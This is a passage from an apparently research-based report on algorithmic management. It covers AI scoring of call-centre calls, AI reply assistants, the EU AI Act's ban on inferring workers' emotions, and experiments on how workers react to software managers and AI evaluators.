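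### A reason, a hearing and a person to answer

A platform can be right to remove a driver and still treat the driver badly. On the Kantian view of dignity, people have reasons for what they do, and an employer who ends their livelihood should want to hear those reasons. A.G. Egwim, a New York driver, told a public hearing that he had lost his account for canceling a ride so he could see a doctor. He asked whether the people at the two companies saw drivers "as human beings at all". The companies may know something he left out, but asking him for his reason would have brought it to light.

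Amazon's warehouse workers also depend on a manager's goodwill, but they can usually find the manager and explain. Aiesha reached many people, but none could correct the mistake. Anderson would call this arbitrary power, even if every representative was polite and every rule consistent, because the driver cannot get an answer from anyone with authority over the decision. Telling drivers the reason for the decision would not be enough to fix that, though a driver who doesn't know the accusation can hardly contest it.

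The threat of deactivation also affects drivers who keep their accounts. In the Texas survey, 65 of the 127 workers were fearful or very fearful of losing access. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch researchers that they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

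## Call centres: AI that scores every call and AI that suggests the answer

Unlike the deactivated drivers, call-centre agents usually have an employment contract and a manager they can talk to. Software has directed and timed their work for decades. Early systems recorded how long an agent talked, but a person had to listen to find out what the agent said. Software can now process the words too. Some systems score each conversation for the manager, and others suggest what the agent should say next while the customer waits.

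### From a recording to a bonus

Leila, an invented agent at a bank's call centre, takes a call from a customer who is furious about a £30 charge. The phone system records the call, speech recognition transcribes it, and a second program scores it, usually in one of two ways. Sentiment analysis rates the mood or tone of the conversation, for example on a scale from −1 to 1. A checklist score depends on whether the agent did certain things, such as confirming the customer's identity or explaining how to complain. A large language model can check every item on every call.

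The scores go to a dashboard, which averages them over the week and ranks Leila against her team. Her manager uses the dashboard to pick calls to discuss with her in coaching. At the end of the month, the average helps determine her bonus.

Errors can enter at any step. The transcript may omit the word "not", or the customer's anger about the charge may lower the score of a call that Leila handled well. Neither mistake is visible in the weekly average her manager sees.

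Employers have a good argument for scoring every call. The old method of scoring a small sample depended heavily on luck, and scoring every call removes that luck. Suppose Leila takes 500 calls a month and handles 90 percent of them well. If a supervisor listens to five, there is a 41 percent chance of hearing at least one bad call, which would put her score at 80 percent or lower.

Scoring every call doesn't remove errors that always go the same way. If Leila and a colleague both handle 90 percent of their calls well, but the software has trouble with Leila's accent and wrongly fails one in ten of her good calls, she will score about 81 percent every month. Her colleague, who has a more familiar accent, will score 90. Scoring more calls makes the wrong figure more stable, and a figure based on 500 calls is harder to dispute than a supervisor's opinion of five.

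### What agents in Britain and Greece report

The most recent British evidence comes from a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers at several call centres, reported in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026). The survey found that employers constantly recorded 81.3 percent of agents in telecoms and finance. This recording typically includes sentiment analysis, but the share of agents with a sentiment score may be lower, because the figure measures recording, which call centres did long before they had AI.

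Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that sentiment-related scores could change variable pay by up to 40 percent. An agent who earns £2,000 a month, £400 of it variable, could therefore lose up to £160, or 8 percent of her pay, because of a score that nobody can explain to her. The 40 percent figure is the maximum the representatives reported, so it doesn't show what a typical agent loses.

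Some workers saw their scores drop after the software arrived and could not find out why. Managers and the software's developers usually tell staff that it analyses only the technical content of a conversation. Many of the union representatives suspected that it also judged tone and might penalise certain accents or neurodiverse employees. Even software that scores only the words relies on speech recognition to identify them, so an accent can affect the score even if nobody designed the software to rate accents.

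Workers felt less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This finding comes from the interviews, and workplaces that let staff challenge scores may also treat them better in other ways. It fits the accounts of Amazon's warehouse workers, who relied on managers to clear unexplained gaps from their records. But in some call centres agents find it hard to get a review at all, and many managers have little understanding of how the software reaches its scores. A manager who listens to the call again can judge whether the agent was rude, but may not be able to say why the software marked the agent down or whether it will do so again.

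*Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) puts more weight on managers than on software. It draws on interviews in 2022 and early 2023 with 34 people, 22 in Britain and 12 in Greece, who worked for the telecoms company BT or for Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other firms. The researchers found some of them through a trade union and others through people they had already interviewed, so the sample probably leans towards critics.

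These workers disliked constant measurement, but many blamed the people who used the measurements. Rhys, who worked for BT, said a bored manager might suddenly decide to monitor a particular statistic. His colleague Sian said if managers wanted somebody out, they would find a way to do it on the system. Dencik and colleagues conclude that workers "see through" the technology to the power relations behind it.

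But software can also make it easier for a hostile manager to dismiss someone, as Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University in Canada, explains in Isaacs (2026), *Angry callers, complex calls*. Many unionised workers can lose their jobs only for just cause. If a manager wanted to dismiss somebody over a bad call, the union used to be able to point to poor training or a good record over the past year. With automatic transcripts, the manager can find every mistake the person has made. Even the best agents make mistakes, so an employer can compile such a list for anyone, and O'Brady says that arbitrators often don't recognise that the employer has singled the worker out.

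The workers in Dencik and colleagues' study also describe conflicting targets. Eva, who worked in Greece, recalled supervisors telling her to show more empathy and also to get to the point faster. Grace, at BT, said that agents hurried customers because they were conscious of the time. She had supervised an older man who listened to the customer before starting the paperwork. This made him slow, and the company eventually managed him out. Luca, at Teleperformance, said bluntly that "you are meant to please the system". Karasek counted conflicting instructions among the demands that cause strain, and an agent who must sound patient while hurrying has little room to resolve the conflict.

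### The Co-op Legal Services case

In October 2026 *The Guardian* reported on a system at Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group. Staff there advise customers on probate, wills and estates, and some callers have recently lost a relative. According to bdnews24's summary of that report, *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), the company had introduced the system for dozens of staff in the previous two months. The system uses an OpenAI model to assess more than 50 aspects of every call. Managers use the pass or fail scores to evaluate staff, and the company also uses the data to increase sales.

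An anonymous employee said that the software monitored every word, unlike a supervisor who occasionally listens in for compliance. A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian".

The company rejected this description, replying that reviewing all conversations allows "more informed support, coaching and development" and helps it meet the requirements of the solicitors' regulator (Rose, 2026, *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*). It had received no formal complaints, and a recent staff survey contained no negative comments about the system. Caoilionn Hurley, managing director of Co-op Life Services, said human judgment and kindness remained central to the work (Tech Times UK, 2026, *'You Are Being Watched'*). The company also described the software as a support tool that makes no decisions.

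The lack of complaints is weak evidence either way. The system was only a couple of months old, and employees who will talk to a newspaper only anonymously may not want to put their names on a grievance. But one or two unhappy employees don't show what dozens of others think, some of whom may welcome better coaching.

The software decides whether an agent passed each item. The claim that it makes no decisions is probably accurate only in a narrow sense, in that no reports suggest it disciplines anybody. There are too many items for careful review to be realistic. An agent who takes 15 calls a day would receive at least 750 of these judgments daily. If 2 percent were wrong, the agent would collect about 15 errors a day. A manager would have time to check a few, most likely on calls the software had already marked as bad.

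### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU bans some kinds of call scoring. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Britain has no equivalent, so the agents whom Pannini and Benassi surveyed do not have this protection.

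The law gives two main reasons. The science behind emotion recognition is weak, and the results may not be reliable across different people and situations. Workers also cannot easily object, because their employer has power over them.

Biometric data are personal data that software derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, including their voice but not written text. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply this distinction to workplaces, including call centres. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists the call-centre examples. An employer may not use webcams and voice recognition to track whether its agents are angry, but the ban does not stop it from using voice recognition to track its customers' emotions.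 The table applies the guidelines to Leila's bank as if it operated in the EU.

| What the software does | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Infers from Leila's voice that she is angry | Banned |
| Detects that Leila raised her voice, without inferring an emotion | Outside the ban |
| Infers from Leila's written messages that she is irritated | Outside the ban |
| Infers from a customer's voice that the customer is angry | Outside the ban, but the bank must not track Leila's emotions too |
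| Infers emotions from Leila's voice for her own training | Allowed if the data do not go to HR |

The last row comes from HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

A transcript is a harder case than an email because software makes it from a voice, but the exemption for text probably still covers it, since it keeps the words and drops the pitch and volume. If so, a firm could avoid the ban by rating the mood of its agents' transcripts instead of how they sound.

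It makes some sense to treat words and voice differently. People choose most of their words, and an agent can reread a transcript and dispute the software's interpretation. They have less control over pitch and volume, which also vary with accent, age and health. Volume can also be a poor guide to mood. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at a power company's call centre in China said the software's emotion labels mostly reflected how loudly a customer spoke. Most of the agents ignored these labels, but they could not do that if their employer labelled them in the same way and linked the labels to their pay.

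However, the imbalance of power between employer and worker is the same whatever the software analyses. An agent can lose part of her bonus because of a sentiment score based on text, just as she can with one based on voice. The exemption for customers also leaves a gap. If a bank ranked its agents by how angry their customers sounded, it would infer only the customers' emotions, but the agents would bear the consequences.

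Data protection law still applies to systems outside the ban. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in its customer calls, and ordered it to stop, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. It also said the bank had to separately weigh its interests against those of its employees, because they were in a subordinate position. An agent could use the same argument against a score based on text.

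The ban's scope is also open to dispute. The GDPR counts data as biometric only if they can identify a person, whereas the AI Act's definition has no such condition. The Commission's guidelines follow the AI Act, but one of the Act's introductory recitals says the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If courts applied the GDPR's narrower definition, many systems that rate a voice without identifying the speaker would fall outside the ban.

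### An assistant that suggests the answer

The best-known evidence on AI that suggests answers is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in a journal in 2025). It covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support by chat to small American businesses for a large software company. The company had bought an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models, which the supplier had trained further on past chats labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions and could send, edit or ignore them.

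The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 agents got access. It had bought a limited number of licences, and only two people could run the training, so members of the same team started at different times. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's change in output with the change among colleagues who were still waiting. In a simplified example, an agent resolves 2.0 problems an hour before getting the assistant and 2.5 afterwards, while colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The assistant's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.3 problems an hour.

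The actual estimate was also 0.3, an increase of 15 percent. Agents finished each chat faster and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they resolved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed. Managers chose when each agent started using the assistant, which could have distorted the comparison, but an earlier pilot that assigned it at random gave similar results. That pilot was small, with 22 agents in the group that received the assistant.

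The average hides large differences between agents.

| Agents | Effect on problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All agents | Up 15 percent |
| Lowest-skilled fifth | Up 36 percent |
| Highest-skilled fifth | No increase, with a slight fall in quality |
| Less than a month in the job | Up by about 0.7 an hour |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

New agents who used the assistant were as productive after two months as agents without it were after more than six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who gained nothing from the advice because they already had those habits.

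Customers also became more polite. In a sentiment analysis of the chats, the average score for customers' messages rose by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. Customers had asked for a manager in about 6 percent of chats before the change, and that share fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the rate of leaving fell by about 10 percentage points from a baseline of 25 percent. This result is less reliable, because an agent can leave only once, so the same agent can't be compared before and after getting the assistant. The firm may also have given the assistant first to people it expected to stay.

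None of these measures comes from asking agents how they felt. The agents' own messages had an average sentiment score of 0.89, which barely changed when the assistant arrived. But the firm trained agents to be relentlessly polite, and the score measured that politeness. Employers who use sentiment scores to see how agents are coping could mistake politeness for wellbeing.

The study also provides little evidence about pay or workload over the longer run. Managers told the researchers that bonuses, which they put at 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay, had probably risen with output, but that firms commonly raise targets when too many people reach them. If that happens, an agent who used to earn a bonus for resolving 2.0 problems an hour may need to resolve 2.3 for the same money, and the assistant would have intensified the work without raising pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that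 the firm could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work.

### Newer trials

The assistant in that study went into use about two years before ChatGPT appeared, and current models are much more capable. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent trial, at the Chinese company Alibaba, that assigned the tool at random. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 chat agents had an assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution, while another 3,045 worked without it. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year.

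The gains were much smaller. Agents with access identified the problem about 3 seconds (7.9 percent) faster. Whole chats, which averaged nearly eight minutes, became about 5 seconds (1.1 percent) shorter. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not fall, so agents were not solving more problems.

The effects were small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Assuming that access made no difference to agents who never used the tool, Ni and colleagues estimate that using it had about four times the effect of having access to it. Even by that estimate, using it shortened chats by only about 4 percent. Alibaba's agents already had a searchable library of standard replies, which may have left less for the assistant to add. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues,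 2025) puts the usual productivity gain in field experiments at 15 to 30 percent, so Alibaba's result suggests that not every call centre will benefit as much. The trial did not use the strongest models of 2026, though, and a better assistant might do more.

Both studies found similar results for the best agents. At Alibaba, the fifth of agents with the highest previous ratings received lower ratings once they had the assistant, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. These agents handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from each customer. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted routines that already worked.

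Only one of the field studies, *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025), measured how agents felt. At a meal delivery company, agents who only answered chats reported feeling better with AI, especially if they were new or had been performing poorly. Agents who also worked in other channels reported feeling worse, possibly because help with chats made their unassisted work seem harder.

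### What suggestions do to discretion

Agents who are free to ignore suggestions have as much formal discretion as before, and they do use it. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, agents followed 38 percent of suggestions on average. At Alibaba, 18 percent of agents with access to the assistant never used it.

But agents may use their discretion less over time. In the earlier study, they followed more suggestions as the months passed. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everybody else, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that an adequate reply is hard to resist when it takes one click and a better one takes thought. Some suppliers present reduced discretion as an advantage. In a press article circulated by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, an employee of the vendor Cresta says that the technology "helps to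 take decision-making responsibility away from the agent".

The suggestions can give beginners more discretion. Somebody in their first week who has no idea why a payroll file won't load has little choice about how to respond, and two plausible suggestions give them more. Karasek's decision latitude also included the chance to develop skill, and the assistant seems to help with that too. When the software failed, as it sometimes did for minutes or hours, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, and the gain grew with experience of the tool. Outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise, but the gain appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. This kind of opportunity to learn matters in Lamers and colleagues' capability approach.

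Qin and colleagues interviewed 13 agents at the Chinese power company, who had an assistant that transcribed calls live and filled in forms. One said he could not do without it, because he could scroll up to find an address the customer had given earlier. He had once got through a call with a broken headset by reading the transcript. Other features made more work. Phone numbers arrived in fragments, and the draft summaries were so wordy that one team leader said she could sometimes have typed her own faster. Several of the researchers work for the power company, and the interviews took place at the agents' workplace, so the agents may have held back harsher criticism.

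Oder and Béland (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, emotional labor, and the quest for sociological and political imagination*, interviewed agents at an Austrian call centre, where faulty AI tools had increased emotional labour, the work of managing one's own feelings to deal with other people's. O'Brady describes a similar effect in North America, where companies push customers towards chatbots that deal with the simple questions, leaving agents with complicated ones from people who are already angry. This doesn't contradict the finding that customers became more polite, because that assistant worked alongside the agent instead of answering customers first. An employer that installs both kinds of AI could make the agent's day harder overall even if each conversation becomes easier.

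Discretion also depends on what happens to agents who reject the suggested answer. Rhys knew nearly all of BT's processes but still had to follow the scripts on his screen, which made his calls longer even though his employer wanted them short. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* compares two groups of customer service workers who had seen the AI give advice they thought was wrong. Those free to use their own judgment felt more autonomy and more control over service quality.

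A target can remove this freedom even when agents are allowed to ignore the software. The AI assistant in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study cut the average chat from 43 minutes to about 39. If the firm then made 39 minutes the target, an agent who preferred to write her own replies could do so only by missing it. Uber drivers face a similar choice when deciding whether to refuse a trip.

### When one tool does both

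The two uses differ most in what happens when the software is wrong.

| | Scoring calls | Suggesting answers |
|---|---|---|
| When the output arrives | After the call | During the conversation |
| Who acts on it | The manager | The agent |
| If the software is wrong | The error stays on the agent's record until somebody corrects it | The agent can ignore it |
| Who gains most | Managers, and agents who get useful coaching | New and less skilled agents |

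The better results for assistance come from tools that left the final decision to the agent, so they do not show that AI in call centres is generally good for workers. Scoring can work the same way if the agent is the one who uses the score. Partnership on AI found that some employers used AI assessments of calls purely for coaching, and workers there adopted the advice that made sense to them. Other employers put the same kind of assessment straight into performance evaluations, where the context of the call was often lost. This made the results more arbitrary, although managers had probably wanted more rigour.

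A 2020 study by O'Brady and Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University examined how management practices affect stress in call centres. O'Brady told Isaacs that, according to survey evidence, customers get better service when agents are free to use their experience and do not fear punishment.

A single product can easily both score calls and suggest answers, because software has to follow a conversation to suggest the next line. The article circulated by AAAI describes conversation analytics that detects how each agent is performing and also recommends what to say next. Even software that only suggests answers can produce data on agents. The supplier in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study could measure what share of suggestions each agent followed, and the researchers used that figure to study learning. A manager could use it to identify agents who did not follow the advice, and if it counted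 towards a bonus, the suggestions would in effect be orders.

A product's label is therefore a poor guide to how it could be used. Burger King is testing an assistant called Patty in employees' headsets at 500 American restaurants, and it can detect whether they say "please" and "thank you". According to Tech Times UK, the company says that this is for coaching and that it does not score individuals on the phrases, though nothing in the technology would prevent it from doing so later.

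Whether it does depends on rules about who may see the data and how they may use it. O'Brady describes North American union agreements that restrict managers' use of performance data to discipline workers, and one that forbids searching calls for keywords. *Contested Automation* (2026) examines how unions contest the effects of such software on call-centre jobs. O'Brady's team also studied call centres in Germany and Italy that could monitor teams but not individuals, in Germany often under agreements with works councils. Managers there often accepted the limit, and O'Brady says it encouraged professionalism. Pannini and Benassi found that British employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, when there was little left to negotiate about its effects on pay and discipline.

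## Experiments on respect: how people react to being managed by software

Workers who complain about software often also have low pay, high targets or a hostile manager, so it is impossible to tell from their accounts how much of the trouble the software causes. Experiments can help separate these causes by randomly assigning people to a software or human manager and keeping the rest of the work as similar as possible. In several experiments, both groups have the same manager, but one group is told it is software and the other that it is human, so any difference comes from what people believe about software. Researchers usually report the size of a difference as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

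### Status and dignity under a software boss

In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) report five studies of status, meaning how much others respect or admire a person. They preregistered all five, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

Four of the studies asked people to imagine being managed by an algorithm. In the first, 229 Americans with full-time jobs rated the status their job gave them, then rated it again as if an AI algorithm had replaced their boss. The average fell from 5.14 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.35). In the second, 203 people without full-time jobs expected less status from remote data work under an algorithm than under a person (d = 0.45). Even so, when the researchers offered to show them real job postings, 51 percent asked for jobs with an algorithm as manager, though Jago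 and colleagues suggest they may just have been curious.

The next two studies tested the explanation that a software boss makes a job look simple because people tend to assume software can manage only simple work. In the third study, 203 participants saw a job with a software boss as less complex (d = 0.43), but the drop in status just missed statistical significance (d = 0.28). In the fourth, 802 people imagined that either they or a colleague had taken a remote data job. They rated the status of a colleague managed by an algorithm at 3.84, compared with 4.32 for a colleague managed by a person. People who worry that others will look down on them for having a software boss may therefore be right.

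In the fifth study, 202 participants thought up a name for a new coffee shop, received written comments from a manager, improved the name and got a score out of 50. The researchers promised $1 to the top 20%. Half of the participants believed their manager was a person and half believed it was an algorithm, but GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote all the comments. A 20-second wait made the human version believable, and ChatGPT had not yet come out, so few people knew that software could write like this.

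The table gives average ratings out of seven, before and after participants dealt with the manager.

| | Before: "person" | Before: "algorithm" | After: "person" | After: "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in the company's eyes | 3.50 | 3.08 | 3.63 | 3.17 |
| Polite, dignified and respectful treatment | 5.21 | 4.86 | 5.49 | 4.95 |
| Trust in the manager | 4.52 | 3.99 | 4.62 | 4.33 |

The second row uses three of Colquitt's questions about respect, which Jago and colleagues reworded to ask how the company had treated people. After the task, the gap was 0.33 standard deviations for status and 0.43 for respectful treatment. Since the same program managed everyone, the label must have caused both gaps. The gap in trust was no longer significant, which might mean that people grow more trusting with experience, but the change was small enough to be chance. The effects were moderate, and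 even people who believed that an algorithm was managing them gave the company 4.95 for respect, well above the midpoint of the scale.

### Autonomy, complaints and output

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, studied how free people feel when a person or software is watching them. In two of their four experiments, students at an American university met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park. After three minutes, each group was criticized in a message for not producing enough ideas, however many it had. In the first of these experiments, with 157 students, the criticism came either from a research assistant or from an account the researchers had set up and named "AI Technology Feed".

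The students then worked alone for five minutes. Those who thought AI was monitoring them produced 6.07 ideas on average, compared with 8.37 under the research assistant (d = 0.52). When the researchers asked for feedback on the study, 30.9 percent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group. One student wrote that the AI "wasn't that accurate", a reasonable complaint, since its message had nothing to do with performance. The research assistant's message was just as inaccurate, but far fewer students objected to it.

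The research assistant had come into the session and spoken, whereas the AI account had sent text, so the two conditions differed in more than the label. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 students, using silent Zoom accounts that sent the same written message for both monitors. The AI group again produced fewer ideas, 6.18 compared with 7.74 (d = 0.43), and reported less autonomy (d = 0.70). The share of students who complained fell to 11.7 percent in the AI group and to zero in the other. This smaller gap suggests that a human presence accounted for some of the earlier difference, though the students were different people. Students who felt less autonomous tended to complain more, but autonomy did not predict how many ideas a student produced, so the drop in output remains unexplained.

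In another experiment, 107 people recalled one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy under AI (d = 0.32) and more desire to resist. These were real experiences, but the two occasions may have differed in more than who did the monitoring. For example, someone might recall an AI system watching an exam through a webcam and a manager sitting in on a meeting.

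### Willingness to help colleagues

Being managed by software may also change how workers treat one another. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five preregistered studies with 3,153 people. In the largest experiment, which the researchers describe in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), about 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company, and either an algorithm or a person guided and evaluated them. The researchers then asked the workers to advise others on writing slogans. Those managed by the algorithm offered about 20 percent less advice, and worse advice, although their own slogans were just as good.

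An employer that measured only the slogans would have seen no harm. Granulo and colleagues attribute the effect to objectification, meaning that people managed by an algorithm come to see others more as objects. Kant's objection to treating people merely as a means usually concerns how employers treat workers, but here it would also apply to how co-workers treat each other. The Amazon worker who stopped caring who was behind a slow figure described something similar, though he oversaw others and the slogan writers did not.

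The same researchers surveyed workers in transport, distribution and logistics and found that those with algorithmic managers were less willing to help others, except where workers had regular social contact. Amazon's warehouses leave little room for such contact. The survey can't establish cause, because workplaces with more social contact may differ in many other ways.

### A warehouse where pickers preferred the algorithm

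The main evidence on the other side comes from real workers doing their usual job. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where pickers collect about 20 items from each list. Half of the workers scanned a barcode to get each new list from a machine. The other half got it from a person who, according to WashU Olin Business School, was secretly following the same algorithm, so both groups had equally difficult work.

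Workers rated the algorithmic process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, and they picked 15.56 to 17.86 percent faster. The difference lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other warehouse workers gave similar results. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the gain was largest among the workers most sensitive to fairness. More than 200 Americans who only imagined doing the job also thought the algorithm was fairer.

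The first experiment recorded almost 4,500 lists but had only 50 workers. Statistically significant effects in small samples tend to look larger than they are, so the true gain may be below 15 percent. It is also unclear whether the pickers benefited. They earned an hourly wage, so they did about a sixth more work for the same money. They may have been happier, but the measurable benefit went to the employer.

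Another problem is that before the experiment, the workers had taken printed lists from a pile on a table, and nobody had decided who got which. Having a person hand out the lists may have raised a new suspicion of favouritism. If so, the results reflect the human distributor making matters worse as much as the algorithm making them better. A third group that kept using the pile would have separated the two effects.

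### Why the results differ

What the software does seems to matter most. Bai and colleagues' algorithm only assigned work, whereas the software in the other experiments judged it. Granulo and colleagues tested this distinction directly by having people read about workplaces where a manager, with or without an algorithm, either evaluated performance or planned schedules. Using an algorithm reduced people's willingness to help others only when it was for evaluation. This happened even though a human manager was still involved, so adding a person to the process may not remove the harm. In many real jobs, though, the two functions are hard to separate, as with Marta's scanner.

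People's reactions to an algorithm also depend on the human manager it is compared with. As far as the pickers in Alibaba's warehouse knew, the person assigning lists could give the easy ones to friends. The human manager in the coffee-shop task was a stranger with no favourites, so the algorithm had no bias to remove. The result from China may therefore apply best where workers already distrust their supervisor.

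Schlund and Zitek's remaining experiment tested whether the purpose of monitoring matters. They asked 814 people to imagine selling by phone, with either an algorithm or a person analysing a sample of their calls. The purpose was either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their development. The table shows perceived autonomy on a seven-point scale.

| Purpose of the analysis | Algorithm | Person |
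|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Help with development | 3.18 | 3.03 |

Compared with a person, the algorithm lowered autonomy only when the purpose was evaluation (d = 0.30). When the purpose was development, autonomy was slightly higher under the algorithm, but not significantly. Intentions to quit followed the same pattern, though the difference in evaluation was only marginally significant. The purpose mattered more than whether the manager was labelled an algorithm or a person. Under the algorithm, changing the purpose from evaluation to development raised autonomy by 0.69, nearly twice the gap between the algorithm and the person in evaluation. A call centre could therefore protect its agents' autonomy more by keeping scores out of appraisals than by having a supervisor do the scoring again.

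These results also help to explain why some people would rather be watched by machines than by other people. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which people accepted tracking more readily from technology alone than from humans, because they worried less about negative judgment and so felt more autonomous. A step counter on a watch, for example, can be less embarrassing than a coach, provided that nobody else acts on the count. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people accept tracking more easily when they experience it as information rather than control.

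Workers may respond badly to software even when it is meant to help them. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe a field experiment at a company that used AI to evaluate employees and recommend improvements. The better quality of the AI's feedback raised productivity, but telling employees that the feedback came from AI lowered it. An employer could keep the gain by hiding the source, but that would be hard to defend if dignity requires employers to be open with workers.

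Bai and colleagues also asked whether the process was fair, while Jago and colleagues asked about status and respect. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that Bai credits the gain to a sense of procedural justice, the belief that a decision was made in the right way. A picker could easily think that an algorithm shares out work without favouritism and still feel that having one as a boss puts her at the bottom of the company.

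These label experiments don't show whether software assigns work better than managers do, because Bai and colleagues deliberately kept the assignments the same. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) let the assignments differ by randomly giving analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points because the algorithm failed to replace managers' discretion in matching cases. Setting a suggested completion date for a case, by contrast, raised timely completion by about 4 points. Workers may like an algorithm's fairness and still lose the benefit of a knowledgeable manager's judgment.

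### Language models as evaluators

Two newer experiments used later language models only to grade people's finished work, not to assign tasks, set the pace or decide who kept the job.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs. Participants earned $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent. Half knew that ChatGPT would rank the captions, and the other half knew that a graduate student would. Those with the AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters versus 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds versus 94). Among captions of the same length, theirs were worse by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation, whether humans or a language model graded them.

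They also pasted in text from elsewhere in roughly 20 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent. Captions with outside help tended to be better, so pasting does not explain the drop in quality. Participants may have guessed that longer captions would score higher with software, much as warehouse workers learn what the scanner counts. Employers have a strong reason to accept some loss of quality, because grading everything cost $11.67 with AI and $6,480 with graduate students.

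Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 American volunteers in the summer of 2025 to write messages encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some volunteers that a group of people would evaluate their message and others that an AI algorithm would. GPT-4 produced the AI's grades. The volunteers rated the AI as less fair, less transparent and less able to recognise a good message. Among those who cared less about food shortages, AI evaluation cut writing time by 36 to 40 seconds, or 12 to 14 percent. Those who cared more worked just as hard under either evaluator.

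Doubts about the AI's competence explained much more of the lost effort than doubts about fairness. Paying for quality made people write for longer but did not close the gap between AI and human evaluation. Telling volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable messages did not close the gap either, although they believed this. A week later, volunteers still considered the AI less fair, including those whose messages it had rated highly.

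The earlier doubts about software as a judge therefore persisted after ChatGPT's arrival, at least for writing. The results on effort are more mixed. Students under a supposed AI monitor produced less, caption writers produced more but worse text, and committed volunteers did not change. Neither experiment repeated the questions about status and dignity, so it is unclear whether a boss built on a modern language model still lowers them.

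GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o are now well behind the best models. That probably affected the results less than one might expect, because participants did the main task before seeing any grades, so they were reacting to the idea of an AI judge. If people come to think of AI as competent, the doubt that held back the food-bank volunteers should fade. A software boss may also stop being a sign of simple work, but workers would still have no one to argue with.

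### Lower pay without lower motivation

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, criticise earlier experiments for using unfamiliar one-off tasks, pretend AI and pay that did not depend on the evaluation. They built a workplace in the video game Minecraft for 382 experienced players, who had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. The players chose their own approach while a visible manager watched. After each round the manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

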